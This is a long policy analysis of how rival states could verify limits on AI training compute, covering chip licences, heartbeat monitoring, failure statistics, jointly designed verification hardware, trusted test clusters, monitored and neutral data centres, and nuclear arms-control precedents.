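After a missed heartbeat, somebody still has to find the chip. With an offline licence, by contrast, the chip stops or slows down unless it keeps receiving permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes such licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of work. Petrie compares his version to a deadman's switch. He argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place, so the chip must switch itself off when signals stop arriving.

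Petrie's licences go to the thousands of security blocks described earlier. Each block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes these numbers to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for each number, and the licence tops up that block's allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block halts a small but essential function, such as directing data to the right part of the chip.

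The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that a thief unplugs and moves will not work. But honest operators would also need new licences after every power cut.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a simpler version that manufacturers could install through a firmware update, potentially within a year. The chip would need secure permanent memory, verified firmware and protection against reinstalling old firmware. Nvidia's H100 appears to have all three, but Scher and Thiergart judge that the protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough on existing chips.

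The length of a licence determines how much work a missing chip can still do. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which gives operators time to restore a failed connection or carry the messages by hand. If a state diverted 10,000 chips just after they had received week-long licences, and moved them without cutting their power, they could perform 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the licences expired. This assumes the rate used in earlier examples, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 40 per cent utilisation, and is more than twice the draft treaty's ceiling for a new model. One-day licences would reduce the total to 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but even a short network failure could then stop legitimate work.

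A milder design lets unlicensed chips keep running slowly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes "severe slowdowns" as an alternative to shutdown. Mistakes would do less harm, since essential services could keep running, but many slow chips could still do a lot of computing together. At 5 per cent of their normal speed, 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 58 days. IAPS mentions slowing the links between chips instead, much as the fixed-set proposal would.

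### A rival's hand on the switch

If the inspecting state issues the licences, it can shut down its rival's AI industry by not issuing new ones. A government that uses AI in its armed forces would have good reason to refuse this arrangement. The idea meets resistance even within one country. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips. It reports that Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The bill's text says it does not require a kill switch.

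One reply is to make licences depend on several states. Petrie suggests that independent parties hold the signing keys jointly, with backups in different places, because losing every key would permanently disable the chips. If the two rivals were the only parties and both had to sign, each could still switch off the other's chips by refusing to sign. With more parties and a majority rule, neither rival could do so alone, but both would have to trust the others. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline set of rules for chips to fall back on, and longer validity periods when the approvers disagree. A refusal to sign would then do less damage, but a long validity period would also give a cheating state more time.

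Alternatively, the inspected state could issue its own licences and give its rival a copy of each one. The chips would count the licences they accepted, and inspectors would compare the count with the copies. The rival would not be able to switch the chips off. The licences would still stop thieves and companies acting without their government's permission, but a cheating government could license its own violation, and the rival would discover this only when it next read the counters. That may be acceptable for an agreement that relies on detection, and it fits the advice of Baker and colleagues to be cautious about verification tools that also enforce the rules.

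### Data centres with no outside connection

Military sites and some AI companies may refuse to connect their chips to any outside network. They could object even to Petrie's licensing requests, which would send out only about 10 kilobytes of data, because that data looks random. If they refuse, inspectors would have to collect the evidence in person.

A sealed recorder in the building could issue the challenges and store the replies until someone came to read them. With hourly heartbeats, each chip should have 2,160 replies after 90 days. If a chip had only 2,100, the operator would have to explain 60 missing hours. The recorder would need its own secret source of random numbers, and both states would have to guard it.

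Inspectors would also want proof that the approved firmware ran throughout. The permanent counter described earlier, which counts every clock cycle run without that firmware, would show whether a silent chip had been working. Shavit's proposed snapshots could show what it had been working on, because the chip stores them until inspectors read a random sample. Both methods work without a network but depend on the chip's security.

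A chip too badly damaged to answer requires a physical check, because an operator could falsely report working chips as broken. The operator could hand over every dead chip to inspectors. They could match each one to the register and then destroy it so that nobody could present it twice.

Serial numbers alone would not be enough to confirm a chip's identity. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left. Inspectors can require a working chip to produce a signature with its secret key, but they might have to examine a dead chip's silicon or fuses.

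Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips, usually within 24 to 48 hours. That deadline could expose a chip smuggled abroad. But a rival government could probably retrieve a chip from a secret site in its own country within a day, so inspectors would have to ask to see it at the declared data centre and allow much less time.

### How many silences are innocent?

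AI chips fail often enough that, in a large fleet, some would stop reporting every day for innocent reasons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the training run mentioned earlier, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 268 of them, equivalent to about 11 per cent of the run's 16,384 GPUs per year.

Meta has since published *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, this was about 40 per cent below the Llama 3 rate. But the paper also gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the rate the smaller job would imply.

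Other operators have measured different things. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many faults requiring repair by the vendor. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced only about 0.45 per cent of them a year. The table scales each rate to a million chips, treating IBM's figure as a rate per chip.

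| Source | Events counted | Events per day among a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | All unexpected interruptions | 470 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | GPU and GPU memory faults | 300 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | All interruptions | 290 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | All failures | 800 |
| *ReviveMoE*, on IBM | Hardware failures | 660–1,640 |
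| Avellar and Grunewald | Physical replacements | 12 |

Some software faults would interrupt a job without stopping any chip's heartbeats, while a failed server could stop the heartbeats of all eight of its GPUs. Based on Meta's figures, a plausible range for heartbeat losses from ordinary faults is from a few hundred to about 6,000 a day.

Many silences would be short. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which operators fixed some failures by restarting the job on the same hardware. This worked for 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. Other silences last much longer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one GPU error on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois put a server out of action for 23 hours. On average, Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5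 per cent of the time. At that rate, 5,000 chips in a fleet of a million would be out of service at any moment.

### What could hide among the failures

Suppose a state with a million chips needs to replace 0.45 per cent of them each year but reports replacing 1 per cent. It could remove about 15 working chips a day and report them as failed. If it ran them together at a secret site as they arrived, they would complete 10²⁴ FLOP after about two months and 10²⁵ after six and a half. By the end of a year, the state would have 5,500 undeclared chips.

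If inspectors knew the true failure rate, they could easily detect the diversion. They would expect about 12 dead chips a day, with random variation of three or four, so 27 a day would soon stand out. Even one extra chip a day would be statistically noticeable after about 110 days, whereas chips diverted at that pace would need 240 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. This calculation assumes that chips fail independently and at a steady rate, which is optimistic because a bad batch or a cooling fault can damage many at once.

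The larger difficulty is agreeing on the expected failure rate. The published figures differ by a factor of 50 or more, partly because they count different things, and the inspected state would know more about its chips than the inspectors would. Inspectors could avoid much of the argument by requiring the operator to show them every chip that had been silent for more than, say, a week. If replacements were as rare as at the supercomputing centre, they would examine about a dozen chips a day. At IBM's rates there could be hundreds, which would require a large permanent staff.

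Handing over dead chips would not expose short, false outages. If a state's servers were available 99.9 per cent of the time but it reported 99.5, it could falsely list 4,000 chips as down at any moment and report each one as working again before the deadline. The hidden chips could perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days without being moved. Improvements in ordinary training software might make this easier. Salpekar and colleagues developed a method that lets groups of GPUs drop out and rejoin while the others keep training. To catch this kind of cheating, inspectors would need evidence of whether the chips reported as down were idle, from tamper-resistant counters or from power meters on each rack.

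All the chips at a site can also stop reporting at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, with causes including network faults, maintenance and a tornado that disturbed its power supply. If a state staged such an outage at a site with 100,000 chips, it could perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one unobserved day. A sealed power meter with its own battery could distinguish a real blackout from a cut network cable. Without one, inspectors would have to reach the site within hours, or be stationed there already, as Scher and colleagues propose for chips that are supposed to be switched off.

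## How can rivals verify each other without a neutral referee?

Two states can use a sealed meter to settle a dispute about a silent data centre only if both trust it. The inspecting state fears false readings, because its rival has housed the device and may have altered it, while the inspected state worries that a device its rival helped design could be used to spy on or sabotage its work. An international agency could vouch for the equipment, but states that suspect each other may also suspect the agency's staff and suppliers.

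A dispute over Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, shows how easily such fears arise. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who reportedly considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature.

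Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, but Nvidia had no practical way to prove that none existed. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may have had commercial motives, since China was promoting its own chips. Still, a mere proposal in Congress had helped cast suspicion on a chip that, according to Nvidia, lacked the proposed feature.

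Custody makes the problem worse, because whichever state last had a device to itself could have altered it. If the inspecting state checks a device and hands it over, the inspected state could alter it before installation. If the inspected state then takes it away to look for hidden transmitters, the inspecting state has to check it again. The states can break this cycle by staying with the device together after the last examination, or by combining several devices so that neither state has to trust every one.

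### Designing a device together

Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers design existing security chips for lower stakes and often tie them closely to their own processors, although starting from one might seem quicker and cheaper than designing a new chip. In a joint design, engineers from both states would have to justify each choice over the alternatives and keep looking for other options until no major participant suspected an ulterior motive.

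Unexplained design choices can create suspicion, as they did with the Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher from the 1970s. Its designers at IBM and the US National Security Agency kept secret how they had chosen the fixed tables of numbers it relied on, and outsiders suspected a backdoor. In the 1990s it emerged that the tables protected the cipher against a form of attack that academic researchers had only just discovered. Designers of later algorithms avoided such suspicion by leaving themselves less choice. The hash function SHA-256, for example, takes its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers.

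No such rule exists for building a tamper-resistant enclosure. Physical protection is a less established science than cryptography, and mathematical proofs are less useful for checking it. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest designing the enclosure jointly from the start, whereas reviewers could check firmware and circuit designs that already exist.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that technical teams from rival states build and test the equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification. Alternatively, the states could publish the designs and pay anyone who finds a flaw, with larger prizes for each new version. Harack and colleagues argue that even great powers would struggle to match that much adversarial testing by themselves. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the device installed in a particular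 rack matches it.

### One device from each side

The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* argues that a chip trusted by both sides is probably unattainable, because each side would fear that the other's spies had compromised the design. But each side would trust its own chips, so Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which each AI chip has two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A state could rig its own processor to output a false statement, but its rival's processor would not output the same one. Other countries could trust the pair unless the two blocs colluded. The extra processor might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost.

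Requiring identical outputs also makes spying harder. If the specification fixes every bit of the output, a processor cannot add a hidden message. Many digital signatures are an exception because they contain a random-looking part that could hide one. The states would therefore need signatures that don't use random numbers, or a way for both processors to contribute to the random numbers. They would also have to fix the timing of each output, since a processor could send a message by varying its delays.

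Another component has to compare the outputs, and whoever controls it controls the result. Aarne and Petrie would place it inside two nested enclosures, one from each bloc. Each bloc presumably knows how to open its own enclosure, so its rival's enclosure is the one that protects against its tampering. The component could be simple enough to make with large, easily inspected circuits.

Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's AI chips. The chips' owner could reduce the risk from a hidden flaw by keeping the enclosure's designers away from the chips. The same exchange would not work for guarantee processors, which read a chip's data and can stop it from working. A deliberate flaw in a guarantee processor's licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. A tamper-responding enclosure poses a similar danger, since a hidden trigger for its self-disabling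 mechanism would also be a kill switch. An enclosure that only records tampering would be safer to accept from a rival.

### A gateway without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues apply the same idea to the data-centre gateway described earlier. They cite a survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique can provide enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. In their design, each state relies only on its own processors and uses passive optical parts to watch its rival's. The inspected state checks the hashes, and both states also see a copy of the traffic after the gateway has overwritten the parts that could hide a message. They can compare the new values with a shared list of random numbers, which their devices prepare in advance and use strictly in order so that neither state can pick a convenient number. The inspected state's equipment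 also controls when the hashes leave, so that the hash processor cannot signal through its timing. An optical splitter then lets the inspecting state see whether its rival changed any hashes on the way.

Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre and contain no software. Optical isolators let light pass in only one direction, so the monitoring state can't use its connection to interfere. States could test both parts with ordinary laboratory instruments, which would be far easier than searching a modern processor for a backdoor.

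This approach suits hashing because every input has exactly one correct hash. Readings from two power meters will always differ slightly, and so may results from two programs that estimate whether a chip is training a model. For those measurements, the states would have to agree on a tolerance, and a state could cheat within it.

### When the devices disagree

An automatic lockdown lets each state switch off its rival's AI chips by making its own guarantee processor produce a wrong answer. Ordinary faults would also cause lockdowns. If a cluster had 100,000 AI chips with two guarantee processors each, and each processor made one error every ten years, there would be 20,000 disagreements a year, or about 55 a day.

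The states could instead let the chip keep running briefly while they investigate. A disagreement proves that at least one device is wrong, but not which one. If the calculation has a single correct answer and the input still exists, the states can run it again on fresh devices from both sides. They could do this on a trusted cluster to keep the data confidential, then take the faulty device apart together. But if the devices measured something that can't be measured again, such as the power a chip used the week before, the states may never learn which was right.

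An agreement would therefore need a rule for disputed time, and the cautious one is to count it as possible undeclared work until the states resolve the dispute. If each disagreement put one hour of one chip's work in doubt, 55 disagreements a day would add up to 5,500 chip-hours over 100 days, far below the roughly 690,000 needed for a run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If each took a week to resolve, the total would be 924,000 chip-hours, enough for a run above that ceiling. A state could exploit this by deliberately causing faults or delaying investigations.

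### Choosing devices at random

Random selection helps when neither state trusts the other to hold a device last. The states could bring 100 identical devices to a room that both guard, draw lots to choose 50 to take apart, and install the rest without letting either side be alone with them. If the manufacturer had altered one device, the examiners would have a 50 per cent chance of selecting it. If it had altered five, they would have a 97 per cent chance of selecting at least one, though they would still have to recognise the alteration. The draw must also be fair, which the states could ensure by generating random numbers together, as they would for the gateway.

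After installation, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has touched a device, usually without revealing the inspected state's work. Harack and colleagues also suggest heartbeat signals every few seconds, which would leave little time to modify a device unnoticed. To guard against copied keys, they propose that both states oversee the supply chain and that inspectors attend the installation.

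### Keys and updates that need both signatures

Verification devices will need software fixes, and whoever can approve an update can change what the device does. Aarne and Petrie propose a basic arrangement in which every state in a small group must sign each update. The manufacturer puts the states' public keys into the device during assembly. Each update expires, perhaps after three months, and the device then locks down unless it has received a new one. If the states cannot agree on the next version, a majority can extend the life of the current one.

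That compromise does not work with only two states. A majority of two is both, so either state could still block an extension, just as it could block a jointly signed licence. A state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips could gain a great deal from blocking an extension. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones in some of its data centres.

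To counter secret extensions, Aarne and Petrie propose that chips attest which version they run. They also propose that each state keep its signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that the state could not issue two conflicting approvals unnoticed. A state could still claim that the chips with the old version were lost in transit. For an agreement that relies on detection, this risk is probably smaller than that of letting either side shut down the other's chips.

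A larger group of states could vote on updates. If an update needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds more than n − k votes. For example, if an update needs seven of ten votes, a state needs at least four to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would come close to requiring all of them to agree. The state most willing to accept risk could then prevent the others from tightening the rules.

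Harack and colleagues describe another use for joint control, in which a data centre encrypts a model as it finishes training. The owner cannot use the model until its rival has completed the agreed checks and released a key, and the rival never sees the model. This gives the owner a strong reason to cooperate, but a hostile rival could delay a compliant model. If the agreement collapsed during the checks, the owner would presumably have to train the model again.

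### What nuclear arms control tried

Cold War negotiators sometimes avoided the problem by leaving out whatever was hardest to verify. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty excluded underground tests because verifying them would have been intrusive. The treaty is cited there as a lesson for limits on AI.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure the yields. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The Americans favoured burying a cable near the bomb and calculating the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, and the two countries tried both methods at both sites. The cable might also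 have picked up signals about the bomb's design, so they added equipment to block those signals.

The experiment helped them agree on a new verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Under the protocol, the visiting side brought two identical sets of equipment for the cable method. The host chose which set to use and could examine the other, much like the random selection proposed for AI hardware. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions the experiment as a precedent and describes research on verification as one of the more suitable areas for cooperation.

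For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union needed special hardware to show that missiles leaving a Soviet factory were permitted types. Harack and colleagues note that work on such equipment began years before the treaty was signed. The Americans used an X-ray scanner at the factory in Votkinsk. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the scanner should operate, the Soviets shipped three missiles without letting the inspectors scan them. Even when a treaty expressly allows a device, the host's objections can keep inspectors from using it.

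In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia wanted to show the International Atomic Energy Agency that containers held plutonium from weapons, but without revealing the plutonium's shape or exact composition. Engineers developed an information barrier, a sealed system that takes a sensitive measurement, compares it with agreed thresholds and shows only a red or green light. Laboratories in both countries built prototypes, but the states never put the system into regular use. Even with an international agency involved, the host's need to be sure that the equipment leaked nothing conflicted with the inspectors' need to be sure that the green light was genuine.

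Britain and Norway began working on the same problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, they reversed their real roles, with Norway playing a state with nuclear weapons and British inspectors representing a state without them. A cobalt source stood in for plutonium. The two countries jointly developed an information barrier even though Britain could not share weapon designs. They did not fully work out how inspectors could authenticate a unit that the host had controlled. They are also allies with little reason to deceive each other.

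*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, describes a way to compare a warhead with a reference warhead by passing neutrons through each, without the detectors ever displaying the sensitive measurement. Suppose 700 neutrons should reach a certain detector through a genuine warhead. The host secretly preloads that detector with a count of 300, so the final reading is about 1,000. Every other detector should also read about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's design. A fake that let 800 neutrons through to that detector would produce a reading of about 1,100, well outside the normal random variation of about 32.

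To stop the host from adjusting the starting counts to suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors is used on the reference warhead and which on the one being tested. A host that had prepared one set for a fake would have a 50 per cent chance of being caught each time, and only a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection over five rounds. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they have no electronics to compromise. The 2014 paper relied on simulations, but a later experiment with metal cubes showed that the principle works. The inspectors still need independent evidence that the reference warhead is real.

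A similar proof for AI might show that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing anything else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) say in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that cryptographic proofs of this kind still require too much computation for all but a few uses in AI.

When electronics are unavoidable, old ones may be easier to trust. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Glaser built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple computers. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. Its makers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a use nobody had yet thought of, and each state could buy old chips independently.

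A processor like this could handle a power meter that takes two readings a second, or monitor the sensors on an enclosure, but it could not hash network traffic. A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, while an early 6502 completes about a million clock cycles in that time, so the chip would have to hash 12,500 bytes per cycle.

### What a computation leaves behind

Past AI computation is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Enriched uranium stays enriched, so inspectors who come to doubt one instrument can return a year later with another. But Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no physical traces. An inspector who examined a chip after a forbidden training run would find the same silicon as before. If a monitoring device turned out to be compromised, the states could rerun the declared work from saved records, but they would have lost their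 evidence that the chip did nothing else.

A monitoring device for AI must work almost continuously for years, whereas an information barrier needs only a short measurement of each container. Nuclear methods are more useful for checking things that remain available, such as a seal, an enclosure or a chip's identity.

Nuclear inspectors can also schedule visits according to breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that AI has no reliable equivalent, because nobody can predict well which capabilities a given amount of compute will produce. States can calculate how soon a group of chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but not how soon it could produce a dangerous model. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse conclude that the hardware should prevent violations as well as report them. Such hardware would make the inspected state's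 fear of sabotage harder to overcome.

### Research that both countries could trust

Some Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. Twelve of them wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They draw on past cooperation and examine how to turn broad goals for AI governance into specific claims that another country can check. They discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat them as complementary.

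Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing, as well as discussions with governments and industry. The paper is evidence that specialists from both countries can agree on a common framework, though it doesn't bind either government.

Security testing may be the hardest part of joint research on verification hardware to share. A laboratory that reports a flaw in a joint device makes the device safer for both countries, but it also reveals something about its own methods of attack. If it keeps the flaw secret, it may later be able to break its rival's devices. The states could reduce the temptation to keep flaws secret by using the same design in their own data centres, since each would then have to worry that the other had found the same flaw.

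## Could jointly run or neutral-site data centres do the job instead?

The two states could agree on who controls the building instead of agreeing on devices. If guards from both sides watch a room at all times, nobody can take a chip from it to a laboratory, so the chip's own security matters much less. Proposals for this come in three sizes. A trusted cluster is a small set of computers used only to test what the inspected state has declared. At a monitored national site, a state keeps its own AI chips but gathers them where foreign inspectors are always present. A shared site is a large data centre that rivals run together or place in a third country, and an agreement could require all computing above the limit to happen there.

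### A small cluster for testing declarations

Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues divide control of it according to what each side fears. The inspecting state supplies, guards and operates the machines so that it can trust their results, while the inspected state controls the surrounding room to keep its models and data from leaving. The inspected state could line the room with metal to block radio signals, search departing operators for storage devices and monitor their screens. Someone might still bribe an operator, but AI companies already run that risk in their own data centres.

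The inspecting state chooses a record to test and sends its choice over a link that only carries data into the room. After the rerun, only a pass or fail verdict leaves the room, through equipment that the inspected state controls.

A verdict can be a single bit, so a thousand verdicts could leak only a tiny fraction of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. But encryption keys are often only 256 bits long, and Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The inspected state has the same records, so it can work out what each verdict should be. If it has been honest, every verdict should be a pass, and a string of failures would suggest that the machines were malfunctioning or leaking information. This safeguard is weaker when the inspecting state wants to run secret tests, for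 example to look for dangerous abilities in a model, but a compute limit mostly needs reruns, whose correct results the inspected state already knows.

Cankaya would put three small clusters inside the inspected state's data centre. Each rival would trust one, and a third party would trust the other. All three receive the same material, and a verdict leaves only if all three produce the same one. Each cluster pairs a fast machine, which may be insecure, with a simple one that checks its work. The simple machine passes on the inputs but withholds the result the operator declared, so the fast machine cannot copy it. That would make it safer to rerun work on the rival's own type of chip, though an operator might find a way to hide the answer in the inputs.

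Harack and colleagues prefer to put the testing facility in a neutral country and let either side wipe or destroy its memory if someone attacked it. Putting the facility in the inspected state's building would mean moving that state's secrets a shorter distance, but the host could seize the inspecting state's machines and test software.

### How large would it have to be?

As with sampling chips for tampering, the number of tests depends on how small a violation inspectors want to catch, not on the size of the data centre. *If you can't trust then verify* gives the rule that if n random checks all pass, inspectors can be 95 per cent sure that less than 3/n of the records are false.

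The cluster of 100,000 chips from earlier examples performs 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Suppose its operator declares one long training job and hides a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling, by falsely reporting it as part of that job. The hidden run would be 0.29 per cent of the total, so inspectors would need about 1,040 clean checks to rule it out.

The work in each check depends on how often the operator saves a checkpoint. If it saves one every minute, there would be 144,000 segments, and the 1,040 checked would be 0.72 per cent of the work. Inspectors with the same 100 days and equally fast chips would need about 720 chips, or ten racks of 72. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $22 million. That is within Cankaya's target for verification equipment, which is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Three separate clusters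 would triple the cost.

With a checkpoint every hour, only about seven of 2,400 segments would be false. To be 95 per cent sure of finding one, inspectors would have to rerun about a third of the work, which would take about 35,000 chips. Frequent checkpoints are therefore essential, but 144,000 of them would fill 2.2 million terabytes if each were 15 terabytes, an assumed size for a model with a trillion weights. The operator could delete most of them once inspectors had drawn each day's sample, but old cases could then not be reopened.

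Checking answers to customers takes fewer chips. At the rate Karvonen and colleagues measured, rechecking 1 per cent of the output from 100,000 chips would take 200 to 300 chips. Cankaya, whose design is mainly for this kind of work, thinks three server racks might be enough.

Low thresholds would be much harder to enforce this way. To rule out a false record of 10²² FLOP, inspectors would have to rerun about half of the cluster's work, even with a checkpoint every minute. At any threshold, they would also miss the forgeries described earlier that reproduce perfectly even though nobody did the original computation.

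When the machines give conflicting results or a test is inconclusive, people may have to examine the material themselves. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could do this inside the facility and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from far away. Because an assessor's memory can't be wiped afterwards as a computer's can, assessors in the most sensitive cases might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable except as a last resort.

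The closest existing test of the idea is the British pilot with Anthropic mentioned earlier. According to Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined also took part, and the pilot showed how several cooperating organisations could inspect the same code before it ran on their private data.

### National chips under constant watch

A trusted cluster tests records, but someone still has to ensure that the records cover every chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does this by requiring each state to gather its chips. They would prefer to monitor chips remotely, but they judge that current chips are too insecure for this and that gathering them is the only feasible option short of destroying them.

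States would have to house every cluster they must register, meaning any with more capacity than 16 H100s, in a declared facility by the same 120-day deadline. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors must be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and a state with too many sites must merge some. Before moving any chips, a state must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and it must let inspectors watch the move.

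Owners would keep their chips. Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100s could stay where they are and install monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger buildings, where their owners could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

Inspectors would be on site continuously, with cameras, power and network measurements, and the right to require reruns of declared work. A training run above 10²² FLOP could start only after both American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing. Inspectors could examine the code and data under supervision but could not take any storage devices off site.

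This level of access has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and Thiergart estimate that joint control of what passes through a data centre's doors could be ready in under two years, since fences and cameras are already standard. Reaching agreement could take far longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a similar body for AI, notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded.

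Cameras and guards can show that nobody has added, removed or opened a chip, but not what the chips are computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is doing. So monitored sites still need the trusted cluster and the measuring devices, though the monitoring makes both harder to cheat.

Military data centres are the obvious obstacle. The draft lets sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign visitors, which would tempt a state to classify its best cluster as sensitive. Harack and colleagues suggest an alternative that they call highly speculative. Both states would inspect and seal a small data centre built into a shipping container, and its owner would then move it to a secret location. If its monitoring signal stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would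 have to bring it back for inspection. The monitoring data might reveal the container's location, for instance if its sensors picked up a tremor that the rival had deliberately caused. States could also restrict containers to running finished models and keep all training at known sites.

### Switching everything off

If monitoring a site fails, the draft falls back on the verified shutdown described earlier, which is easier to check than any other claim about a data centre. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts when they are busy. The 290 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would draw 0.2 megawatts. Normal variation in power use would hide that at a working site, but it would be noticeable at one that had shut down. Inspectors could also seal the circuit breakers open, and they would not need to trust any chip.

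However, the claim that chips are idle costs the owner more to maintain than any other. The chips in the example are worth $3 billion. If they became obsolete after five years, leaving them idle would waste about $1.6 million a day, not counting the building or lost income. The state with more chips would give up more, and both would lose services that people and companies depend on.

A shutdown is also easy to reverse. If a state expelled the inspectors and turned the chips back on, it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and one of 10²⁶ in 29 days. The same is true of any monitored site on a state's own territory. The other side would know at once, but it might have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage of consolidation that gathered chips are easier to disable by force if a state breaks the agreement, but the state that owns them may see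 that as a reason to refuse.

### Moving the chips abroad

If the chips were in a third country, a state that left the agreement would lose them. Scher and colleagues mention this as a way to discourage withdrawal, but leave it out of their draft. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move computing to neutral data centres gradually and at the same pace, so that each had more and more to lose by quitting. They add that inspectors would have fewer sites to watch and more reason to trust them, and could test models on machines in the same building, so nothing confidential would have to leave it.

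The largest technical gain is that verification would depend much less on chip security. No owner would be alone with the hardware long enough to extract a key or install altered firmware, and the two states could require both to approve each job before it starts. They would still have to look for hidden functions that might leak data, but they would no longer need a chip that can withstand years of attack in a rival's laboratory.

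In exchange, they would take on several new risks:

- *Seizure.* A host can always take a building on its territory by force, whatever the agreement says about who guards it. It can also refuse entry to staff and equipment. Harack and colleagues argue that a facility used only for verification would give its host little power, especially if there were several in different countries. A site with a large share of the world's AI chips would be a much greater prize.
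- *Theft.* Each state's most valuable models would be in a building full of its rival's guards and engineers. Harack and colleagues say that no publicly known method can fully secure even an ordinary data centre against the most capable attackers, and that joint access makes the problem harder.
- *Sabotage.* The right to wipe all memory in an emergency is reasonable in a testing facility, where the owner has another copy. At a site used for training, it would let either state destroy months of the other's work.
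- *Unequal access.* The states would have to divide the computing time. An equal split would favour the one that brought fewer chips, while a split by contribution would preserve the leader's advantage.
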